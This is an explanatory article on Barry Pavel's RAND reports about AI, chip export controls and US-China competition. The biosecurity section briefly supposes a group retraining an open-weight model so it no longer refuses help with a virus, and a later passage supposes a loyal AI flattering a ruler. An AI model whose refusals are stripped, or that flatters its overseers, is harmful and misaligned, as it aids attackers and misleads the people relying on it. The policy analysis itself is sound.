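# Barry Pavel on AI and the rivalry between the United States and China

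## Barry Pavel's career and public statements on AI and China

Barry Pavel is an American defense strategist. He worked in the Pentagon and on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. He then directed a center at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and in 2022 moved to RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US government. Pavel is the first author of two RAND publications on how artificial intelligence (AI) could shift power between countries, and these contain the detailed arguments about AI and China published under his name. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) discusses who might end up controlling AI and how governments should respond. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes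 eight imagined futures in which much more capable AI raises or lowers the power of the United States and its rivals.

### A career in defense planning

Most of what follows comes from an undated Atlantic Council profile. Pavel spent almost eighteen years as a career official in the Pentagon's policy office, a total that seems to include a final posting at the White House. From 1993 to 2006, Pavel worked mostly on strategy and planning, including the defense side of NATO's first enlargement after the Cold War, the major strategy reviews of 1997 and 2001, and deterrence policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pavel also worked on a method of long-range planning that allowed for "strategic shocks", events that could change the Defense Department's role in national security. In a later Pentagon post, Pavel worked on the department's first strategy for deterring cyberattacks.

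From October 2008 to July 2010, Pavel was senior director for defense policy and strategy on the NSC staff, under George W. Bush for the first few months and then under Barack Obama. He oversaw four Pentagon reviews, including one on nuclear weapons. He then joined the Atlantic Council as the first director of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security.

Pavel seems to have come to AI as a strategist rather than a technologist. The Warsaw Security Forum's *Barry Pavel*, a conference profile, lists research interests including geopolitics, Indo-Pacific and trans-Atlantic security, economic security and US defense posture, but not AI. His RAND work on AI may continue his earlier work. The 2025 report dwells on unlikely events with very large consequences, which is close to planning for strategic shocks, and the 2023 paper compares AI with the regime that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.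 But Pavel had seven co-authors on the report and six on the paper, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

Aviation Week's *New Positions, Promotions, Honors And Elections, Sept. 12, 2022* (2022) reported Pavel's move to RAND as vice president and director of the National Security Research Division. RAND (2026) announced on May 26 that Anu Narayanan, the division's acting director since February, had become its permanent director. The announcement does not mention Pavel, and RAND's *Leadership* page did not list him as of July 2026. He could still work at RAND, since the page covers senior managers and board members but not ordinary researchers. The Atlantic Council profile calls Pavel a distinguished fellow there, but it is undated and does not mention RAND, so his current position is uncertain.

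### Statements in Pavel's own name

On August 4, 2022, Pavel gave a talk for Lockdown University, an online lecture series. The organizers described Pavel (2022), *Tensions Over Taiwan*, as an account of the growing friction over the island among Beijing, Taipei and Washington, with Taiwan's lead in technology as a main cause. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had landed in Taipei two days earlier, and China began large military exercises around the island on the day of the lecture. The description does not state a thesis or mention AI, but it shows Pavel linking the contest with China to the technology industry two months before the United States restricted chip sales to China and fifteen months before the first RAND paper on AI.

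The other item is an interview, "From AI to the Arctic, Understanding the Future of Security", which RAND published on December 19, 2025, five months after the second report. The title places AI within a wide range of security topics and does not mention China. RAND filed the interview under commentary, and in 2011 it described commentaries by its staff as the writers' own analyses, not RAND's. In that respect, an interview is a better guide to what one person thinks than a report with seven names on it.

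Little on AI has surfaced under Pavel's name alone, so anyone who wants his opinion on chips or on China's prospects in AI has to rely mainly on the texts he co-authored. He may have said more, since people in such posts speak on many panels that leave no transcript.

### Reading a co-authored text as one person's view

Pavel, Ivana Ke, Lea Sabbag and Gregory Smith signed both publications, so a view that appears in both could belong to any of them. The first person in a list of authors usually led the work, but the order does not show who wrote which sentence or whose views were overruled.

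It is fair to assume that Pavel was willing to sign the claims and recommendations the texts make directly, but the views and scenarios they describe are not necessarily his. The 2023 paper reports a consensus among the technologists, policymakers and scholars consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. It also contains a scenario in which three Chinese organizations announce such a breakthrough. Quoting that scenario as Pavel's forecast would reverse what the paper reports. The 2025 report is more explicit, calling its scenarios fictitious and stating that they were chosen for the size of their consequences, not their likelihood.

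The first text belongs to RAND's "expert insights" series, which offers perspectives on current policy issues. The second is a research report, with a methods section, an account of 26 interviews, and acknowledgments of two peer reviewers. Peer review makes a text more careful and probably less personal.

Who paid matters because the division Pavel led depends on defense work. According to RAND's *About NSRD* page, its task is to help the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, and the wider national security community. Pavel also directed the National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research center within the division. Its sponsors, according to the profile *Barry Pavel*, include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense intelligence agencies. Readers might therefore expect the Pentagon to have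 commissioned a paper on AI and China from its director.

No defense client set the question for the 2025 report. Pavel and colleagues state that gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's operating income paid for it, and that the work took place in the Technology and Security Policy Center. That center belongs to the Global and Emerging Risks division, so Pavel, the head of RAND's defense division, wrote the report outside his own division. The gifts raise the question of donor influence, since donors have opinions about AI too and the funding note does not name them. RAND says in general that donors have no influence over findings, on the page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, a different center in Global and Emerging Risks. It is less clear who paid for the 2023 paper, and the later report's funding does not show who did.

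### The terms

The 2025 report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far outperforms humans in every field. The authors note that researchers define AGI in several ways, and they put little weight on their own definition because they are mainly interested in the effect of very capable AI on world politics. The 2023 paper mentions AGI once, as something that may arrive, and does not define it.

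Much then depends on who develops AGI and how many actors do. In the 2025 report, centralization means the degree to which one actor or a small coalition, rather than many actors, controls the development of AGI. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain in power for whoever develops a technology first. Winning such a race helps the winner only if the AI system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, which researchers call alignment.

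Governments that want to slow a rival have to find something they can withhold. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The file is easy to copy, and some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall these open-weight models after release. The computing power used to train and run AI, called compute, is much harder to move unseen, because it comes mostly from advanced chips in large data centers, and very few companies can make those chips. An input that scarce is a chokepoint, meaning that whoever controls it can deny the technology to others. Governments usually do this through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a license for it.

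They are a policy of denial, which tries to keep others from getting a dangerous capability. The alternative is resilience, which limits the harm once others have it, for example through hospitals that can cope with an engineered virus.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The US Commerce Department issued its controls on October 7, 2022, with the stated aim of keeping advanced computing from China's military. The rules covered both finished chips and the means of making them.

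A seller needed a license to send China any finished chip that reached two thresholds at once. The first was a speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered the A100, designed by the American company Nvidia and then a standard chip for training AI. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16), and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials would presume against granting most licenses.

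The rule tested the links because training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave fast chips idle. But it covered only chips that met both thresholds, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, with the same arithmetic speed and links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the link test, which brought the A800 under the controls. In the first RAND paper, published seventeen days later, Pavel and his colleagues judged that hardware controls would not be enough in the long run.

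Buying chips is only one way to get compute. The 2022 rules did not stop a Chinese company from renting time on restricted chips in a data center abroad, and they did not cover model weights.

Taiwan is involved because Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the A100. A rule covering only goods that leave American ports would have missed most of the trade, so Washington used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some of these. If a Chinese firm sends TSMC its own design for a processor above the thresholds, TSMC needs an American license to deliver the chips. In practice, the arrangement depends on TSMC to check who its customers are and on Taiwan's government to support the policy.

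The rest of the rules were meant to stop China from making such chips itself. American equipment and parts bound for Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory now needed a license. Processors counted as advanced if they belonged to the generation the industry labels 16 or 14 nanometers, or to a finer one. American citizens, residents and companies also needed a license to help those factories, and equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days.

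The United States could not restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment alone. American firms lead in several kinds of chipmaking machine, but Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with them directly, and Japanese companies supply many of the specialized chemicals. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and it also dominates the older generation of printing machines. The Dutch government had kept the newest type from China since 2019, but the older type remained on sale, and the October rules did not cover machines built in the Netherlands or Japan with little American content. Without further restrictions, Chinese factories could have replaced much of the American equipment with Japanese and Dutch machines, and American firms would have lost the sales for little gain in security. The US government spent the following months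 persuading both governments to impose their own controls. Japan's restrictions, on 23 types of equipment, took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September.

An AI processor is of little use without very fast memory beside it, and two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of the world's supply of that memory. Both also run large memory factories in China. The October rules, applied strictly, would have cut those factories off from American equipment and spare parts, so the US government gave the two companies a one-year exemption.

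## The 2023 paper on AI and the rise and fall of nations

*AI and Geopolitics* is a short paper organized around four near-future scenarios that differ in who controls the development of AI. Pavel and colleagues showed the scenarios to technologists, policymakers and scholars, asked for criticism, and drew findings and recommendations from the discussions. They do not say how many people they consulted or how they chose them, so readers cannot judge how broad a reported "consensus" was. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

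### Four scenarios

In one scenario, the situation of 2023 continues. American companies stay in the lead, while the government barely regulates them and hopes to buy what they invent. Companies direct almost all the research money, and officials understand the technology less well than the engineers do.

In the second scenario, fear of a catastrophe leads the US government to seize control of AI, perhaps with allies such as the United Kingdom. It gains a monopoly over computing resources, data centers, advanced algorithms and talent, and runs AI as a state project like the Manhattan Project. Other governments might then start their own programs for fear of being left behind, and the economies of countries that cannot keep up might suffer.

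The "Chinese Surprise" scenario is modeled on the shock of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. In it, Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough after policymakers in the advanced democracies have played down Chinese progress. The Chinese organizations have generous state funding, data from a huge population, and computing infrastructure that industry, universities and government share. American leaders fear that China will gain a military advantage.

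In the last scenario, the hopeful one, governments, companies, universities and civil society groups form a consortium, pool their computing resources, test AI systems together and set standards for responsible use. The authors call it a consortium of great powers in the scenario's title but do not say whether it includes China, without which it would look more like an alliance.

### The forecast on China

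The experts thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance because the United States was better at empowering private companies to innovate. Pavel and his co-authors agreed that China was unlikely to catch up in breakthroughs, but added their own forecast that it might lead in building existing AI into its workflows, weapons and other systems, because it had a record of refining technologies that others had invented and the Communist Party favored uses of AI across society.

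Three years later, no Chinese company has taken the overall lead, but several are close behind. The Chinese startup Moonshot launched its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on October 23, 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its main index. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index from the same firm to measure the gap in days, counting from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the 29 days between. Claude Fable 5.2 then led with 368 points to Kimi's 337. China leads among models that anyone can download,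 since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Raschka compared only models available to the public, and labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Moonshot's own tests.

Such claims need outside checks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about two months behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the gap at about eight months, based on tests that CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. DeepSeek's model nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved 46 percent of the unpublished reasoning puzzles in one test,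 while GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent.

CAISI also combined its tests into one scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time, so a gap of eight months can be large in practice.

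Other estimates mostly fall between these. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, which may explain much of the difference.

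The first half of the forecast has held so far if a "major new advance", which the paper never defined, means overtaking the United States. But the experts' reason for their confidence looks weaker now. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) attributed the constraints on Chinese labs to a shortage of compute, caused by American export controls and limited capital. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan accepted that Chinese labs had trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, but argued that this did not fully explain their progress and that they had also made real innovations. Some of the strongest Chinese models have also come from startups like Moonshot, not from the state-backed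 alliance in the "Chinese Surprise". That is closer to the private innovation that the experts considered an American strength.

### Chinese adoption of AI

There is less evidence on the second half of the forecast, though China's policy fits it. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI across the economy through programs such as "AI Plus", which covers manufacturing, health care, education and government services. The robot maker Unitree reported building more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and Chinese carmakers are testing such robots on assembly lines. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

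None of this shows that Chinese organizations use AI more or better than American ones. Downloads reflect the choices of developers around the world, and Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A robot on a trial assembly line may not do much useful work yet. Chan also credited American firms with driving the spread of AI through the economy and said Waymo and Tesla are widely regarded as leaders in self-driving technology. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly cautions that the contrast between an American push for the frontier and a Chinese push for adoption is real but obscures questions about each country's capacity to spread the technology.

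The political scientist Jeffrey Ding had raised that question before the RAND paper came out, in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023. He distinguished a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions, and noted that a military may be the first to field an advanced system but fail to adopt it across its units. Ding is known for arguing that China is weaker at spreading technology than its inventions suggest, which is nearly the opposite of what Pavel and his co-authors expected. Their claim about weapons is the hardest to check. On that subject, Chan testified only that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, which is evidence of intent rather than success.

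### Extinction, democracy and AI as an actor

The paper's policy advice addresses many dangers besides China. Pavel and colleagues list human extinction as the most extreme. Their example is an AI-enabled catastrophe in which a well-designed virus spreads easily, evades detection and destroys civilization. They do not estimate how likely this is, and they think governments will need new rules whether or not AI threatens human survival.

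Pavel and his co-authors consider the threat to democracy serious, though less so than extinction. Citing the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they write that democratic government would be in danger if AI systems gained power over people. Even without that, authoritarian regimes, terrorists and criminal groups could use AI to spread disinformation and manipulate public opinion.

The paper's most unusual claim, coming from defense analysts, is that AI could become a geopolitical actor in its own right. The authors write that AI could have "motives and objectives that differ considerably" from those of governments and companies. States would then have to deal with machines at least as intelligent as people. The authors add that humans do not understand how AI systems "think" and cannot foresee all the effects of their own commands. But they present AI as an actor only as a possibility and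 do not explain how it would become one, and none of their four scenarios includes an AI system that pursues its own aims. The 2025 report develops that case. The authors' general outlook in 2023 was calmer, and they expected humanity to "muddle through" a mixture of benefits and harms.

### Why denial alone would fail

The policy argument begins with nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually takes large, specialized plants. Inspectors can monitor the plants and account for the material, which gives governments a chokepoint.

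The authors think AI has nothing comparable. Data and computing power are available to companies of all sizes. Nobody can predict where the next big advance will come from, so regulators do not know whom to watch. As computing power grows and developers make models more efficient, more people will be able to build powerful applications. Governments are also slow and pay too little to attract scarce experts.

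The authors therefore conclude that policies "aimed solely at denial will not work" and that controls on hardware will not prevent harm in the long run. Governments should put more effort into resilience, above all against biological threats, but also against cyberattacks and attempts to undermine democracy. They could create new capabilities for this or expand existing agencies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

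The word "solely" matters because denial could fail as a complete policy and still be worth having as part of one. Elsewhere the authors write, without that qualification, that regulation cannot contain AI at all, which is a much stronger claim and harder to defend.

### The example of a biological attack

Pavel and his co-authors say biosecurity is probably the most critical area for resilience, but they do not work through an example of an attack. Suppose a small group wants to use AI to help it make and release a dangerous virus. As long as only a few companies have models good enough to help, denial can work fairly well, because those companies can guard their models' weights, train the models to refuse such requests and close suspicious accounts.

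This protection weakens once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The group can then run the model on its own or rented machines, where no company sees the questions, and can retrain it not to refuse. American chip controls would not help much, because they restrict sales to particular countries and the group might be in Europe or the United States.

The group would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders, which is also a form of denial, though it applies to biology rather than AI. The authors do not discuss that option. If the attack went ahead anyway, the number of deaths would depend on resilience. Laboratories would have to detect the new disease early, hospitals would need protective equipment and spare beds, and manufacturers would have to produce tests and vaccines quickly. These preparations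 are useful whether a virus comes from an AI-assisted attack, a laboratory accident or nature, and nobody has to predict which model an attacker will use.

But resilience is weakest against the paper's worst case, a virus that evades detection. Early warning would fail, and a vaccine takes time. The first authorized Covid-19 vaccines came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. This is a good reason to keep some denial in the policy, because even a temporary barrier gives governments time to prepare.

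How much time governments would have is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier models within a year. If dangerous biological skills spread at the same rate, governments would have a few months before such a skill reached an open-weight model and perhaps a year before it reached home computers. Biology may not follow this pattern, but a government that waited for the first warning before building laboratories and vaccine plants would probably be too late.

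### Are advanced chips a chokepoint?

The obvious objection is that AI does have a chokepoint in the advanced chips that the United States had begun to keep from China a year before the paper appeared. The paper itself supports this objection. The authors write that companies with vast computing resources lead development at the frontier, and their government takeover scenario depends on a monopoly over compute and data centers. If compute were as widely available as they claim elsewhere in the paper, nobody could monopolize it. Chan's testimony also supports the objection, since a shortage of compute would hardly constrain Chinese labs if they could easily get more.

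The reply is that chips determine who reaches a capability first and how long they have it alone. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. According to Chan, Chinese labs, short of chips, have concentrated on such methods, for example by designing models that use only part of their network for each piece of text. Chan concluded that export controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress.

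A case from cybersecurity shows what happens once a capability has spread. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The practical response now is to build resilience by getting fixes to users faster.

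Both sides are partly right, because they have different dangers in mind. A terrorist group may need only one copy of a capable model. A state that wants to run huge numbers of copies for research, intelligence or war still needs many chips, even if each copy becomes cheaper. Chip controls therefore make more sense for limiting a rival power than for protecting against small groups. The 2023 paper treats these problems together, but its case against relying on hardware controls is stronger for terrorism than for the contest with China.

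The recommendations also contain a tension. Among possible new measures, the authors suggest controls on whether certain highly capable models "can be proliferated", or passed on to others. These controls would apply denial to models instead of chips. This is consistent with the rest of the paper if denial is only meant to buy time, and weights are easier to guard before publication than to control afterwards. But it would require every leading developer to cooperate, including those in China, and an American rule alone could not stop Moonshot from publishing its weights.

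American policy has not moved in that direction. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. At RAND itself, Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, called for stronger American support for open models to counter Chinese influence.

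Developers can also limit a model before they release it. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately restricted Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Such limits are voluntary, though, and a single developer who releases a model without them can make the same capability available to everyone.

### Supporting innovation while reducing risk

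Pavel and his co-authors attributed the American lead in AI to innovation. They did not want to slow American AI down, and they wanted the government to fund more innovation through national AI resources and modest support for universities. Academics had produced much of the theory behind existing systems, and some experts believed the next breakthrough could come from smaller models with new designs. By 2026 Chinese labs were working hard on efficient designs, while university researchers in the United States, according to Chan, still lacked the compute available to companies.

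The authors also proposed challenge grants, which reward work toward a chosen goal, and publicly owned data sets for research. Both would let the government steer AI toward socially useful purposes without banning anything. More broadly, the authors thought governments could offer companies economic incentives in exchange for influence over how they develop AI. But public data and research money might also spread dangerous capabilities, and the authors do not explain how to prevent that.

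Two other proposals put more pressure on developers. The first, uniform liability rules, would make clear when a developer has to pay for harm its AI causes, which gives companies a financial reason to be careful. These rules would work best for ordinary harms, because no company could pay for a pandemic and an American court might struggle to collect from a foreign developer that had given its model away. The second would set requirements for how AI should be assessed. The difference between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's is a good argument for such requirements, since a government that relied on DeepSeek's tests would have thought China was six months closer to the frontier.

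Finally, the authors wanted governments and leading companies to forecast risks together, run wargames and make joint plans for AI-enabled disasters. Companies know what their models can do before the public does, while governments know more about hostile states and run the emergency services. For instance, a wargame on an engineered virus could show whether a company that noticed a suspicious user would know which agency to call.

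## The 2025 report on export controls, allies and the contest with China

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and ask who would gain power from it and who would lose power. They do not try to predict whether or when it will arrive.

### How the authors built their scenarios

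Pavel and his co-authors borrowed from assumption-based planning, a method that RAND researchers set out in 1993. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, then choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption starting to fail. If a plan depends on the Netherlands keeping chipmaking machines from China, for example, a new Dutch export license would be a signpost. Pavel and his co-authors applied the idea to imagined futures, describing each one in a short story and then explaining what would have to be true for it to happen. They do not list signposts, so readers have to work out for themselves which events would show that a future is becoming more likely.

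The authors began with the academic literature, found little theory on the subject, and added statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios, then revised them after discussing them in 26 confidential interviews, each about an hour long, with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers.

The 26 experts interviewed saw earlier drafts, not the final eight scenarios. Those drafts were mostly about whether humans would manage to govern AGI, and only one described a country or alliance coming to dominate, without naming it. The interviews are therefore not evidence that the experts endorsed the published scenarios about the United States and China. The interviewers also asked which outcome was most likely, but the appendix on the interviews gives only broad themes and no count of the answers.

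The report states several other limits. Its scenarios were chosen for impact over likelihood, so it does not claim to cover every possibility. The interviews were mainly with AI experts, which may have tilted the scenarios toward technical factors. That could matter a good deal for the parts on China, since someone who understands AI models may know little about Chinese politics or Dutch trade policy.

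Nearly all the interviewees ranked China second in AI, behind the United States. They credited it with many skilled developers, several large technology companies and state support, but disagreed about which policies would widen the American lead. This assessment sounds more respectful of China than the consensus in the 2023 paper, but the questions were different, and the interviewees may have been too.

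The final grid has two rows, for how many actors are in the lead, and four columns, for who gains.

| | The United States gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

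The authors admit that the grid's rows and columns affect each other. A government that restricts chips changes how many actors can build AGI, and cheaper training makes the restrictions less effective. The grid also has no column for a world in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense. The authors include that case in the first two columns because such gains usually favor one side.

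### Two futures in which the United States gains

In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan develop AGI. AGI does not upset the military balance, because defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones. The United States and its allies pull ahead by adopting AGI quickly in business, science and government, while jointly withholding chips, data and other inputs from China and Russia. European and American regulators agree on a common approach, so developers can sell new systems in both markets.

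The authors say many policymakers and technologists hope for this future, but a lot has to go right. The United States has to stay ahead in research and keep attracting talent. AGI also has to make money, because private companies pay for most American development. Chan testified that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. If the returns disappointed investors, the authors think the government would have to invest much more. Developers also have to make AGI reliable, and the allies have to stay united. A split among the allies could probably end this scenario fastest, since one government could undo a joint restriction by resuming sales.

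The New '90s scenario is named for the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival. AI favors attackers, for instance because it is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of development instead of letting the technology spread, and it decides who gets access. Other countries create comparable systems more than a year later and put them to use years later.

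For this to happen, the United States would have to depend on other countries far less than in the coalition scenario. It would also have to protect its models from theft, solve alignment, and find that AGI does not weaken public support for the state. Self-reliance looks like the weakest of these assumptions. In discussing the coalition, the authors write that the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. The New '90s includes large-scale production of advanced chips, but the authors do not explain how American companies would replace TSMC's factories or ASML's machines. The American lead would also have to grow to more than a year. Raschka's and CAISI's comparisons put strong Chinese models about three to eight months behind.

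### Two futures in which China gains

In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny the other research and resources, and both end up with roughly equal AGI. The report counts this as a gain for China because the United States loses the clear economic and military edge it had before. Both countries deploy autonomous weapons, quarrel over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and try to lock other countries into their own AI systems. They have little room to cooperate on safety.

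This outcome requires AGI to be expensive but not too hard to get. If it became cheap, many countries and groups would have it, and the contest would no longer be between two powers. If denial worked, the United States would pull ahead. To lower the risk of war, the authors suggest more openness about AI development and "Track Two" diplomacy (informal talks between experts outside government).

Cold War 2 is probably the closest of the four to the situation in December 2026, since Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leading labs despite American export controls. But the two countries are not equal. Chan told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI.

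The Authoritarian Advantage scenario is more about using AGI than inventing it. China leads in adopting it across society and gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and turns to protectionism, which slows its economy and strains its alliances. The scenario fits awkwardly in the row where one actor leads development, but it is consistent with the 2023 forecast that China might be better at adopting AI than at making breakthroughs.

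The main assumption is that AGI would fix old weaknesses of authoritarian government. Central planners have never had enough information to run an economy well, and dictators get bad advice because subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. AGI could process far more information, and the authors suppose it would be "inherently loyal and presumably truthful".

That is a lot to assume, since the same report treats alignment as unsolved. A system trained to be loyal to a ruler, on text from which censors have removed criticism, might flatter the ruler as much as a minister would. The scenario would also fail if democracies found ways to cushion job losses and keep the public's trust. American chip controls play almost no part in it, and stricter ones would do little to prevent it.

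### What chip controls can do

Pavel and colleagues are interested in centralization partly because governments can influence it. A government that limits where advanced chips go also limits how many large clusters exist and who can build AGI. The interviewees mentioned other ways to influence centralization, including controls on the models, rules on who may do AI research, and funding a few developers or many. None of these measures guarantees that the few developers able to build AGI will be American or that their systems will be safe.

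The 2025 report acknowledges that chip controls need allies, and cites American cooperation with Japan and South Korea as a model. It also proposes that allies offer each other research partnerships and a large shared market. This would give something in return to a country like Japan, whose companies lose Chinese customers when it joins the restrictions.

A harder problem is that being first may not matter much. The authors write that a "fast follower", a country that quickly copies the leader, might get all the benefits it needs, but that a follower without enough compute might never catch up. They leave the question open.

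Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* connects this question to the speed of AI progress. It cites an article by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They argue that if superintelligence is achievable, rivals could not imitate it quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as it can enforce them. If progress levels off instead, a rival has time to catch up, and the case for strict controls is weaker. A six-month lag might then do China very little harm, though it could do great harm if the leader's AI were speeding up its own research.

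Officials' beliefs about first-mover advantage in AI could affect their decisions before anyone knows whether that advantage exists. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on RAND exercises in which participants advised on an imagined AI crisis. Belief in a first-mover advantage led participants to favor more aggressive responses.

### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 report cites the AI diffusion rule as an example of a rule that could centralize AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and it also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the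 law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American partners and allies.

RAND published the report less than two months later, with the example still in a footnote. The rule's failure is better evidence for another of the report's points, that conflicting interests among allies can undermine controls.

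Policy on direct sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip weakened to comply with earlier limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how it reversed the decision three months later. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. By late 2025 Nvidia had permission to sell vetted Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that President Trump first asked for half the proceeds from the H200 and settled for 25 percent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption against granting licenses for chips of this class with case-by-case review.

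The government then licensed 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had requested. Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's was 75,000. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms it says have Chinese military backing.

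Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, quoted a Commerce Department official in July as saying that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing's import restrictions were one reason. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under a licensing system. Each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance outside the mainland, and Chinese chips had taken over much of the market.

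Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products to China in its third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

None of the report's scenarios includes China turning down American chips. Beijing seems willing to accept less compute now so that its own chipmakers have customers. If those chipmakers improve enough, Washington will lose much of its power to withhold technology from China. Supporters of the sales can argue that strict controls would speed up the chipmakers' progress, but looser controls may not slow it much, because Beijing limited imports even when Washington was willing to sell.

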